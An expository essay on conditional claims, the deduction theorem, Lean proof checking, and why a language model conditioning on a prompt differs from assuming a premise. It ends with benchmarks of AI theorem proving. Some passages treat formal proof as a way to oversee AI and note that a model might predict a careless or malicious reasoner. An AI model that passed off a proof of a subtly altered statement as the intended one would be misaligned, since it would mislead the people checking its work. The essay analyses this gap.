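# Getting language models to produce checkable proofs of conditional claims

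## Conditional claims and proofs that a machine can check

A conditional claim has the form "if these premises hold, this conclusion holds". A premise is a statement an argument takes as given, and the conclusion is what the argument arrives at. Nearly every theorem in mathematics has this form, and so do many claims outside mathematics, such as "if the load stays under ten tonnes, the bridge will stand". A reader who doubts the premise can still accept the claim, since the claim is only that the conclusion follows from the premise.

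People now ask language models for conditional claims and for arguments to support them. Often the person asking can't judge the argument and has no particular reason to trust the model, so the argument has to be in a form that someone or something else can check. It may be a formal proof that ordinary software can verify, or prose whose steps a reader or another program tests one at a time. In both cases the checker has only the written premises, but the model's output also depends on many other things.

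A language model is a program that predicts text from earlier text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it gives high probability to the words that came next. Further training rewards useful or correct answers. The program writes by computing probabilities for the next fragment of text, picking a fragment, appending it and repeating. Each pick depends on all the text so far, including the user's request (the prompt), the earlier conversation and any pasted documents, and on what training left in the weights. "Context" means all of these influences except those the claim lists as premises.

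### Entailment and derivation

"The conclusion follows from the premises" has two exact meanings in logic, one about truth and one about rules. In the first sense, premises *entail* a conclusion when no assignment of true and false to the basic statements makes every premise true and the conclusion false. A conditional can be true without its premise entailing its conclusion. In *The Deduction Theorem (before and after Herbrand)*, the philosopher Curtis Franks describes a host who promises a guest a ride to a concert if the guest arrives before three. The guest arrives in time and gets the ride, so the promise was true, but arriving early did not entail getting a ride, because the host could have broken the promise without contradiction.

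A *derivation* is a finite list of statements. Each line must be a premise, an axiom (a statement that the whole formal system accepts without proof), or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. In the simplest systems the only rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Checking a derivation means going down the list and confirming that each line is one of these three kinds. The checker doesn't need to know what the statements are about or why anyone chose those steps. For the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", Paul Bernays showed in 1918 that a conclusion can be derived from premises exactly when the premises entail it.

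### The deduction theorem

Mathematicians usually prove "if A then B" by supposing A, working their way to B, and then declaring the conditional proved. The deduction theorem justifies the habit. Write Γ for any set of premises, ⊢ for "makes derivable" and → for "if … then". The theorem is

Γ, A ⊢ B  if and only if  Γ ⊢ A → B.

In words, B is derivable from Γ together with A exactly when "if A then B" is derivable from Γ alone. A small case shows an assumption coming in and going out again:

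```
1.  A → B     premise
2.  B → C     premise
3.  A         assumption, introduced here
4.  B         modus ponens, lines 1 and 3
5.  C         modus ponens, lines 2 and 4
6.  A → C     assumption on line 3 discharged
```

Lines 4 and 5 depend on the assumption A, but line 6 depends only on the two premises, because A is now a condition within the statement. Logicians call this *discharging* the assumption. They also use the term when someone proves A separately, because modus ponens then gives C without assuming A.

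Line 6 does not follow by modus ponens, so the theorem needs a proof. In one direction, if we have a derivation of A → B, we can add A as a new line and get B by modus ponens. For the other direction, Franks presents an argument that logicians usually credit to Jacques Herbrand's 1930 thesis. It starts with the derivation of B from Γ and A and puts "A →" in front of every line. The new list has gaps, and two axioms are enough to fill them.

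- Where the old line X was a premise from Γ or an axiom, keep X, cite the axiom X → (A → X), and apply modus ponens to get A → X.
- Where the old line was A itself, the new line is A → A, which has a short proof of its own.
- Where the old line X came by modus ponens from Y and Y → X, the new list already contains A → Y and A → (Y → X). The axiom (A → (Y → X)) → ((A → Y) → (A → X)) and two uses of modus ponens give A → X.

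The new list ends with A → B, and no line above it assumes A. Besides proving the theorem, the argument gives a procedure for turning any derivation that uses an assumption into one that doesn't. The theorem doesn't hold in every formal system. Alfred Tarski treated it as a condition that a system may meet or fail, and on that view a system that fails it has no real "if … then".

Gerhard Gentzen went further in the 1930s and made discharge a basic rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* describes a proof in his natural deduction as a tree with the theorem at the root and the suppositions at the leaves. Modern proof software works in much the same way.

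### Premises that cannot hold

In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so every conditional with a false premise is true. For example, "if 7 is even, then 7 is divisible by 10" is true but useless, because applying it would require a proof that 7 is even.

Contradictory premises do more harm than a premise that merely happens to be false. The claim about the bridge doesn't apply on a day when a twelve-tonne lorry drives across, but it can apply again the next day. Contradictory premises, however, imply every conclusion. If n is both less than 3 and greater than 5, it follows that n equals 100 and also that n does not equal 100. A claim that is true only because its premises cannot all hold is called *vacuous*. Its proof may be flawless, and a program that checks only the proof will accept it. The usual safeguard is to give one case in which all the premises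 hold.

Reasoning from an impossible premise still has a legitimate use. Gottlob Frege, who built the first formal proof system, was wary of inference from mere assumptions, but he granted that if 2 is less than 1, and whatever is less than 1 is greater than 2, it follows that 2 is greater than 2. Since that is false, at least one of the assumptions must be false too. The reader of such a proof by contradiction learns that the premises conflict, which they wouldn't learn from a vacuous claim presented as a discovery.

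### Why checking is easier than finding

If a proof takes twenty steps and ten moves look reasonable at each step, a blind search may have to try 10²⁰ sequences, while checking a given proof means inspecting only twenty steps. For logic with "for all" and "there exists", no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists, but a program can check any proof it is given in full.

Prose proofs only partly share this advantage, because their authors skip steps. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture on stacking spheres in 1998, twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then set out to have a machine check the proof, a project that ran from 2003 to 2014. Much of the work in such projects is writing out the steps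 that the prose leaves to the reader. Language models now do much of this writing. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It came as roughly 17 million lines of code, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so no person will read all of it.

The code was in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that software can check. Lean has two layers. The outer layer is large and extensible. It fills in details, runs automatic search routines called tactics, and translates the result into a minimal logical language. The inner layer, the *kernel*, is a small program that only checks proofs in that minimal language, step by step. A faulty tactic or a language model can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it.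 Readers therefore need to trust only the kernel, rather than the whole library of tactics and whatever wrote the proof.

Lean's designers kept that code small deliberately. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), they had seen another proof assistant, Rocq, suffer from time to time because many features interacted inside its kernel, and they wanted simpler foundations and several independent checkers. A small kernel can still have errors. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Lean's developers closed three routes to a proof of a false statement in September 2026, all found by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. Each required a deliberately constructed input, which is one reason to check doubtful proofs with more than one kernel.

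The kernel's guarantee is also narrow. It certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what anyone meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) draws a "trust boundary" at this point. Logicians and programmers call the match between the formal statement and the intended meaning *fidelity*. A theorem's name doesn't guarantee fidelity, since a user can attach the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a quite different statement, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns. Still, the kernel leaves people much less to check. Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages to prove but one line to state, so a person has to read only that line. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses this example to argue for formal proof as a way of overseeing AI. It also considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no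 proof at all.

### A theorem in Lean, line by line

Here is a complete Lean proof that a number divisible by 4 is even.

```lean
theorem even_of_four_dvd (n : Nat) :
    (∃ k : Nat, n = 4 * k) → (∃ m : Nat, n = 2 * m) := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  refine ⟨2 * k, ?_⟩
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces `n`, an arbitrary natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line is the claim. The symbol `∃` means "there exists". The part before the arrow is the premise that n is 4 times some k, and the part after the arrow is the conclusion that n is 2 times some m. The words `:= by` open the proof.

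`intro h` introduces the assumption by moving the premise out of the goal and naming it `h`, which leaves only the conclusion to prove. This is line 3 of the derivation above in another notation. The `obtain` line unpacks `h` into a number `k` and the fact `hk` that n = 4 × k. The `refine` line supplies 2 × k as the m that the conclusion requires, with `?_` marking the remaining proof, that n = 2 × (2 × k). `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves this using `hk`.

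No line discharges `h`, because Lean does so by the way it represents proofs. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The tactics build that function and the kernel checks that it has the right input and output. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to 12 must supply the input, a proof that 12 = 4 × 3, and gets back a proof that 12 is even. The example of 12 also settles that the claim isn't vacuous. By contrast, Lean accepts the following without complaint:

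```lean
theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

Here each premise has a name and appears in brackets before the colon. In Lean these are called hypotheses, and they mean the same as premises to the left of an arrow.

### One assumption in three places

A printer folds booklets from whole sheets, four pages to a sheet, and a customer wants a proof that the number of pages is even. The assumption that the page count is divisible by 4 can go into the theorem as a **hypothesis**:

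```lean
theorem pages_even (pages : Nat) (folded : ∃ k : Nat, pages = 4 * k) :
    ∃ m : Nat, pages = 2 * m :=
  even_of_four_dvd pages folded
```

Whoever reads the statement reads the assumption, and whoever applies the theorem has to justify it.

In a different file the same assumption can be an **axiom**:

```lean
opaque pages : Nat
axiom folded : ∃ k : Nat, pages = 4 * k

theorem pages_even : ∃ m : Nat, pages = 2 * m :=
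  even_of_four_dvd pages folded
```

The keyword `opaque` introduces a number whose value is hidden from proofs. The theorem now looks unconditional. To find the assumption, `folded`, a reader must run `#print axioms pages_even`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems.

Some entries in such a list are harmless. Lean has three standard axioms for ordinary mathematics, set out formally in the *Axioms* chapter of its language manual. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` produces an object of a given kind from the fact that one exists. Teaching notes from the Lean Forward project explain how it follows from this axiom that every statement is either true or false. Many proofs need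 none of the three. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) shows an empty list for the theorem that a + b = b + a, and all three axioms for a proof of "P or not P" that splits into cases.

Any other entry needs checking. `sorryAx` means that the proof has a gap, since `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A custom axiom such as `folded` means that the proof assumes the axiom is true, which Lean cannot test. The manual gives an example that declares a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. Lean's *Comparator* can compare a submitted theorem's statement and axioms with a trusted copy.

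Stating A as a hypothesis is logically equivalent to adding it as an axiom. By one of Herbrand's versions of the deduction theorem, P is derivable in a theory with the extra axiom A exactly when "if A then P" is derivable in the same theory without that axiom. An auditor who finds a custom axiom can therefore ask for it to be moved into the theorem's statement as a hypothesis, where every reader will see it.

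The third place is the **context**. The customer mentions the folding in the prompt and asks a language model whether the page count is even. The model answers in prose that it is. Someone who receives only the answer won't find the premise in it and can't run a command to list it.

Asking for a Lean proof helps, though less than one might hope. The kernel never receives the prompt. If the file introduces `pages` as an opaque number and omits the axiom, no valid proof that `pages` is even exists, so the missing assumption shows up as a failure. But the model can also write this:

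```lean
theorem pages_even (sheets : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, 4 * sheets = 2 * m :=
  ⟨2 * sheets, by omega⟩
```

The kernel accepts the proof, the statement has no hypothesis about folding, and the listing contains no custom axiom. The theorem is about four times a number of sheets. The model was told in the prompt that this is the number of pages in the booklet, but a reader without the prompt has only the theorem's name to suggest it. The prompt affected the proof by changing the probabilities of the words the model wrote, not by serving as a premise from which anything was derived.

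## Why conditioning on a text is not the same as assuming a premise

A language model that reads "suppose A" and then writes B is computing probabilities, although it seems to be drawing a conclusion from a premise as a mathematician does. A high probability of B given A is not a proof, or even the probability of a statement that anyone could try to prove. Conditioning on a prompt that contains A also doesn't amount to assuming that A is true, because a text can contain false sentences.

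### Probability, implication and proof

Let A be "it rains tomorrow" and B be "the club cancels the match". Suppose the chance of rain is 10%, and the chance of a cancellation if it rains is only 20%, because the pitch drains well. Out of 100 such days, 90 are dry, 8 have rain and a match, and 2 have rain and a cancellation.

The *conditional probability* of B given A looks only at the ten rainy days, two of which bring a cancellation:

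P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2

The *material conditional*, the "if … then" of classical logic, is false only on the 8 days in 100 with rain and a match, so it has probability 0.92. This exceeds the conditional probability P(B | A) by P(not A) × P(not B | A), here 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The gap is never negative, and it can be close to 1 when A is very unlikely.

*Derivability* is not a number. We can't derive "the club cancels the match" from "it rains", and the figure of 0.92 is no evidence that we can, since dry days account for nearly all of it.

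Someone who expects a dry day, and expects the match to go ahead even in the rain, will reject the claim "if it rains, the club will cancel". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), Dorothy Edgington argues that people who judged such claims by the material conditional would have to accept almost every "if" statement with an improbable condition, and could not tell the believable ones from the rest. She thinks the material reading does little harm in mathematics. The deduction theorem also requires this reading. As long as "and" and "not" keep their classical meanings, the step from "Z follows from X and Y" to "'if Y then Z' follows from X" is not valid for any stronger sense of "if".

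A conclusion validly derived from uncertain premises can itself be uncertain. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that in a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (one minus its probability) never exceeds the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. If two premises are each 99% likely, the conclusion is therefore at least 98% likely, but a hundred such premises may guarantee nothing. For example, in a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on are each 99% likely, but together they entail that no ticket wins, which is certainly false.

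If A entails B, then B has probability 1 given A under every assignment of probabilities that gives A a nonzero probability. But a high probability of B given A under a single assignment does not prove that A entails B. A language model has only the assignment its training produced, and a probability of 0.99 or even 1 under that assignment may reflect only what the training data happened to contain.

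### Ramsey's test and Lewis's result

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how two people argue about "if p, will q?" when both are unsure of p. He wrote that they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and working out how strongly to believe q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test, and it suggests that one's confidence in "if p then q" should equal P(q | p).

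David Lewis showed in 1976 that there is no statement "if A then B" whose probability always equals P(B | A). So when a model gives B a probability of 0.98 after A, we can't assume that 0.98 is also the probability of one definite statement that somebody could write down and try to prove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose there is such a statement, written A > B, and suppose the rule continues to hold when someone learns a new fact. Anyone who learns B must now give A > B the probability of B given both A and B, which is 1. Anyone who learns that B is false must give it probability 0. The original probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each discovery was:

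P(A > B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B)

So whenever A leaves both B and its opposite possible, P(B | A) would have to equal P(B), meaning that A couldn't make B more or less likely. But if the club never cancels on a dry day, the chance of a cancellation is 0.02 overall and 0.2 given rain. The supposed statement therefore can't exist.

The same article gives a smaller example of the mismatch. If a, b and c are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the probability of a given "a or b" is 1/2. Every statement about which of the three holds has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none has probability 1/2. Philosophers still debate ways around Lewis's result, and Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an incomplete later proposal by Lewis himself avoids it. Lewis's result matters for formal proof because a kernel can only check statements. The material conditional is a statement, but its probability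 is not the one a model computes when it predicts B after A.

### A sentence on the page and a fact in the world

So far A has been a fact about the weather, but a language model receives text rather than facts. *Heads or Tails* (2025) formally defines the model's probabilities as conditional on a string of text fragments. "The text contains the sentence A" is a different condition from "A is true", and the two can lead to very different predictions.

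Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues develop this point in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use powerful predictors safely. They liken a model trained only to predict text to a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things, the writing reaches the internet, and a developer collects it as training data. Prompting the model means conditioning on certain words having turned up in that data, which they call an *observation conditional*. With a real camera pointed at a diamond in a vault, one can ask what happens next given that the picture shows a diamond, but not given that the diamond is there, because a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the lens.

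A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the training data contains 900 accurate news reports and 100 stories. Ten of the reports and 30 of the stories open with "A wolf came into the village last night." Nine of those ten reports mention that someone called a warden, and so do three of the 30 stories. Going by the reports, if a wolf really comes into a village, there is a 90% chance that someone calls a warden. But only 12 of the 40 texts with that opening mention the call, so a perfect predictor gives that continuation a probability of 30%. This probability is lower because the opening sentence is good evidence that the author is telling a story.

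Conditioning on a text differs from assuming a premise even when the conclusion follows strictly. If a witness in a story says that the wolf was either grey or black, and that it wasn't black, then assuming both statements are true makes it certain that the wolf was grey, but the next page may still reveal that the witness was lying.

The user could put a newspaper's name above the sentence, which would shift weight towards the reports. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a web address attached to a document is another observation, which someone could have faked. What a model infers from an observation also depends on its other information. In their example, a model predicts what follows the news that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little other information, it might infer that Hubinger was moving home to be near family. Given that Hubinger grew up in the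 Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. Deriving a conclusion from a premise doesn't involve guessing how the premise came to be true.

The cases also differ when the premise is impossible. A textbook proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is. That supposition has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero, and the Ramsey test gives no result. One can still validly derive consequences from the supposition. A language model can also continue the text, because the *words* "suppose that the square root of 2 is a fraction" are common and a familiar proof usually follows them.

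All this assumes that a language model is a predictor of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues list rival descriptions, such as a collection of rules of thumb or an agent with its own aims, and they were unsure how well their description fits models further trained on human ratings. Such training might well teach a model to treat "suppose a wolf came into the village" as an instruction and to answer 90%. But that would be a learned habit, and the definition of a language model doesn't guarantee it.

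### Words that the reader or the model put there

In the wolf example, the predictor behaves as if it had found the sentence in a document, when in use a person typed it. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, treat this as the difference between observing something and intervening to bring it about. They suppose that a writer first chooses a topic, which then shapes both the opening of a text and its continuation. In their example, people talk about the weather 75% of the time and tell fairy tales 25% of the time, but the two are equally likely when the opening is "It is a sunny day". A model trained on these conversations will continue that opening with weather half the time. But if someone forced every conversation to begin with those words, people's choice of topic would stay the same, and the weather would follow 75% of the time.

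In the wolf example, forcing the opening sentence on a randomly chosen author gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The probability is therefore 90% when the sentence is true, 82% when someone imposes it and 30% when a reader finds it. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner offer their picture of writing as a hypothesis. They measured statistical patterns in generated articles but didn't test the hypothesis directly.

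The model's own words raise the same problem. During training, the earlier words always come from the data, but in use the model builds on what it has just written. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Each machine is equally likely to be the best one, and a player who knows which is best picks it 60% of the time. If a model trained on such players picks the third machine at random and loses, its estimate that the third machine is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats its own pick as evidence of expert knowledge, the estimate rises to 33%. In the paper's simulations, models that did this tended to repeat earlier choices and often settled on the wrong machine.

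A model writing an argument may guess at line 5, then at line 9 make the mistake of trusting that guess because a competent author would have had a reason to write it. In a derivation, a line is justified only by a rule and the earlier lines the rule is applied to, no matter who wrote it.

### Adding text and adding premises

A match will very probably light if you strike it, but very probably won't if you dip it in water first. With conditional probabilities, adding a condition can make a likely conclusion unlikely, whether the conditions are facts or texts. If the next sentence about the wolf is "It cleared its throat and asked for the mayor", the reports are no longer plausible sources of the text, and the warden becomes very unlikely to appear.

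In classical logic, by contrast, a conclusion B that is derivable from a set of premises is also derivable from any larger set. The original derivation still works because each of its lines is still a premise, an axiom or the result of a rule. For example, adding a hypothesis about the colour of the paper to the theorem about booklets doesn't require any change to the proof. Even if the new premise contradicts the others, B is still derivable, though the theorem becomes vacuous.

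AI researchers have designed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which new information can invalidate an earlier conclusion, because everyday reasoning, such as concluding that a struck match will light, seems to need them. Lean's logic is monotonic, so a proof that depends on the match being dry must include that assumption or another that implies it. A model conditioning on an ordinary prompt can rely on the match being dry even if nobody mentions it, and adding one sentence to the prompt can reverse its answer.

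### What the model used, and how to take it back

Each line of a derivation cites the lines it came from, so a reader can trace the conclusion back to particular premises and see which ones were not used. A language model's output comes with no such record. The model can write "by the second assumption", but it predicts that phrase the same way it predicts the rest of the text, and the phrase may not describe what influenced the answer.

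Deleting a sentence from the prompt and running the model again can show whether the sentence influenced the answer, but not whether it supports the answer. A sentence may sway the answer by making the author sound confident, and deleting a premise that the proof needs may change nothing because training had already supplied the same information. Hubinger and colleagues also count some forms of further training as conditioning, and the influence of that training is even harder to test this way because there is no sentence to delete.

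Discharging an assumption has no counterpart in prediction. When a model writes "suppose A", reasons for a page and concludes "so if A then B", the words "suppose A" are still in the sequence and still affect every word that follows. Deleting them wouldn't undo their effect, because the sentences the model wrote under their influence would remain.

### Common ground

People also rely in conversation on assumptions that nobody states. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines this shared background in terms of *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A proposition is common ground in a conversation if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Suppose Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and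 Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water. Bob may let the error stand, since both know which man Alice means. It is then common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

Acceptance in this sense is close to what a mathematician does with a premise and quite unlike being told something. Stalnaker observes that when somebody speaks, even a listener who refuses to change any opinion about the subject will come to believe that the person has said it. Conditioning on a prompt that states A guarantees at most that a model takes into account that A was stated. To reason within common ground, the model would also have to hold A fixed without taking it as evidence about anything else, and keep track of what the user takes for granted.

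The second task is hard because information can enter the common ground without anyone stating it. If Alice says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport", Bob learns that she has a sister and accepts this without comment. Two speakers can also take different things for granted without noticing, which Stalnaker calls a defective context.

Such background affects which conditional claims people accept. In the earlier paper *Indicative Conditionals*, Stalnaker imagines investigators who know that the murderer used an ice pick but not who the murderer was. They will agree that if the butler did it, he used an ice pick, although this doesn't follow from the butler's guilt alone. Stalnaker therefore distinguishes entailment, which holds between propositions regardless of context, from *reasonable inference*, in which anyone who accepts the premises in a suitable conversation is committed to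 the conclusion. A proof checker has no access to the conversation and can test only entailment, so someone has to add the premise that the murderer used an ice pick.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), some philosophers think Stalnaker's theory is absurd to require that speakers each have infinitely many beliefs about beliefs in order to share common ground. The article also says that a later version of the theory contradicts itself, by holding both that shared belief always brings shared acceptance and that people sometimes share a belief they won't openly accept. A rival view describes common ground in terms of norms, such as what the speakers have committed themselves to. This view may suit proofs better, because whoever makes a conditional claim is bound by its list of premises, and a reader can check the list without knowing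 what anyone believes.

### McCarthy's logic of contexts

In the early 1990s, John McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context* proposed a formal treatment of context that programs could use, in which contexts are objects that formulas can name. McCarthy uses "context" more broadly than usual, for any setting in which statements hold, including a theory whose assumptions someone has written out in full. The basic formula, ist(c, p), means that p is true in the context c. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court justice" is true in the context of American legal history. A program that labels each statement with its context can store both without confusing them.

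To reason inside a context, the program enters it, and later leaves:

```
1.  ist(c, p)      given
2.  p              enter c; the system records the dependence on c
3.  q              inferred from line 2
4.  ist(c, q)      leave c
```

McCarthy compares entering a context c to making an assumption in natural deduction, and compares leaving c to discharging that assumption. Moving a statement from one context to another requires an explicit rule, which McCarthy calls a *lifting* rule. In one suggested use, an air force and an engine maker have databases that list prices for the same jet engines under different assumptions. A program should adjust a price for those differences before copying it from one database to the other.

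McCarthy's program would put the talking wolf in a "stories" context and would need a lifting rule to carry any conclusion about it into "reports". A predictor instead estimates the probability that the text is a story and blends story and report continuations in proportion. To meet McCarthy's requirements, a model would need to label every statement with its context, record which conclusions depend on which context, and have rules for moving between contexts. McCarthy also wanted programs to store the reasons for each belief alongside it, and thought that computers should generally not make assertions that a listener has to interpret charitably.

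Proof assistants already provide much of this when every assumption is listed. Conversation is harder because, as McCarthy conceded, nobody can list all the assumptions that the participants share, and a context may amount to an infinite and only partly known collection of assumptions, some of them about what words mean. The notes do not define a context, and McCarthy doubted that programs reasoning on their own would work much like this procedure of entering and leaving contexts. The scheme therefore describes what a reasoner would have to keep track of more than how to build one.

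### How a predictor can still write a valid proof

Whether a derivation is valid depends only on its lines, not on how its author found them. A proof found in a dream, or by a program choosing symbols at random, could be valid. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics has learned that "suppose A" usually introduces consequences of A and that "hence if A then B" usually closes the argument. It can write an assumption at the top of a proof and discharge it at the bottom as correctly as a person can, although no process inside the model discharges the assumption. When the proof is in Lean, the kernel checks every step.

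Checking also removes a worry that Hubinger and colleagues raise about models that reason step by step in prose. On their account, trusting the steps means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting, and that reasoner might be careless or even malicious. We can check a formal derivation without knowing which reasoner the model is predicting.

However, the reply covers only the proof. The model also chooses, or helps to choose, what to prove, and everything in the prompt can affect that choice. In the booklet example, the model built the folding into the statement, and a kernel wouldn't reject the proof for that. A kernel can't check whether a proof of "if A then B" answers a question about A as the user meant it, or whether the user would have accepted A on seeing it written out.

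Proofs in prose raise a further difficulty because no proof kernel checks them. Readers are least likely to notice that a step uses an unstated assumption when they share that assumption. The investigators would accept the sentence about the butler and the ice pick without a second look, and so might a second language model trained much like the first. Experiments are needed to measure how often models told to suppose A also use other information.

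Finally, the reply applies only when the model produces a derivation. If the model answers that B doesn't follow from A, or stops after an hour without finding a derivation, there is nothing to check, and a low probability for B is not evidence that a derivation is impossible. Showing that B doesn't follow requires a possible case in which A is true and B is false, such as a rainy day on which the teams play the match.

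## Benchmarks of formal proof writing

A kernel can't check whether a model has proved the claim its user had in mind. Benchmarks of formal proof writing don't test this either, because the examiner writes each theorem in Lean, including its premises, and the model supplies only the proof. In July 2024, language models were very bad at writing these proofs. Tsoukalas (2024) announced PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, on a Lean forum and reported that the methods tried so far had together solved one of its 640 Lean problems. By August 2026, a single system had solved the whole collection, which had grown to 672. Better models and changes in how people run them each explain part of the improvement.

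### How a model produces a Lean proof

The simplest method is to ask the model for a complete proof, check it, and ask again if it fails. Because the kernel rejects bad proofs, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and one success in a hundred is enough. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Tree search instead builds the proof one step at a time, and Lean displays what remains to be proved after each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way when it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

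Repeated sampling does badly on hard theorems because each attempt starts from scratch. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in 128 attempts at each.

Showing a model its mistakes can help it write proofs. Lean's compiler reports errors, such as a misnamed theorem or a step that leaves something unproved, which the model can use to repair its proof. On 30 of the easier problems from an olympiad-style benchmark, Kung and colleagues found that Gemini solved 20% with 128 independent attempts and 36.6% with a single attempt and up to 20 repairs. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically to write Lean, solved 10% with independent attempts and 6.6% with repairs. Narrow training on proofs doesn't seem to teach the skills needed for repair, such as interpreting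 an error message in a long exchange.

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) measured how much each component of a proving agent helps. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random PutnamBench problems, starting with sampling alone and adding one component at a time. Compiler feedback gave the largest gain. Memory gave the second largest, since a model that saw only its latest attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. Letting the model keep short notes worked better than showing it its last five attempts, and cost less. The smallest gain came from tools for searching the web and Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems, even though misusing Mathlib was the largest source of errors.

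Many systems also have the model write a plan in ordinary language before it writes any Lean, but a plan alone isn't enough. When Kung and colleagues gave Gemini a correct prose proof of each olympiad problem, it solved no more of them in 128 attempts than it had without the proofs. For that model, at least, the difficulty was mostly in writing the Lean.

Developers can also use the checker during training. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a model trained partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In one exercise, the model must prove or disprove a theorem. It submits a proof, reads the compiler's response and revises until it succeeds or its budget runs out. No person has to grade the work, and persuasive prose earns no reward. However, the model learns little from a theorem so hard that every attempt fails. Requena and colleagues describe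 two remedies from earlier projects. One project trained a second model to invent theorems that the prover could only just prove. Another split hard theorems into parts and trained on the parts that the prover solved.

### One lemma in LEAP

Kung and colleagues' system, LEAP, combines most of these methods without any special training. One of their published examples starts from an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, in which c₀ is not zero. For each k, the terms up to c_k are the coefficients of a polynomial, P(x) = c₀ + c₁x + … + c_k xᵏ, which has at most k real roots (values of x that make it zero). The task is to prove that for some k the polynomial has fewer than k distinct real roots.

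LEAP first tries for a direct proof. The model writes an argument in prose, translates it into Lean and repairs the result using the compiler's messages. If this fails, the model writes a *blueprint*, a prose plan that reduces the theorem to several lemmas (smaller theorems proved on the way to a larger one), and turns the plan into a Lean *sketch*. In the example, the sketch defines K as c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and picks a k that is at least 2 and also greater than K. In outline it runs:

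```
1.  P has at least k distinct real roots     assumption
2.  P has exactly k, and its degree is k     lemma A, from line 1
3.  k ≥ 2                                    lemma B
4.  k ≤ K                                    lemma C, from lines 2 and 3
5.  K < k                                    lemma D
6.  P has fewer than k distinct real roots   lines 4 and 5 conflict;

line 1 discharged
```

The sketch states the four lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs, but the main argument must not contain `sorry`. If the compiler accepts the file, LEAP has a checked proof of the conditional claim that the theorem holds if the four lemmas do. The model chose these lemmas itself, and LEAP must still prove each one.

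Lemmas B and D follow at once from the choice of k, and lemma A follows from the limit on the number of roots. Most of the mathematics is in lemma C. Its hypotheses are that c₀ is not zero, that k is at least 2, and that P has degree k and exactly k distinct real roots. The model wrote a separate blueprint for it:

- For each root, multiply all the other roots together and then multiply by c_k. Call the k results z₁ to z_k.
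- Standard formulas connecting a polynomial's roots with its coefficients show that the squares of the z's add up to K.
- The product of the z's is c_k × c₀ᵏ⁻¹, apart from a possible minus sign. This is an integer other than zero, so the product of their squares is at least 1.
- If k non-negative numbers have a product of at least 1, their average is at least 1. The k squares therefore add up to at least k, so k ≤ K.

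For instance, 2 − 3x + x² has roots 1 and 2. The z's are 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 5, and K is 3² − 2 × 2 × 1, which is also 5.

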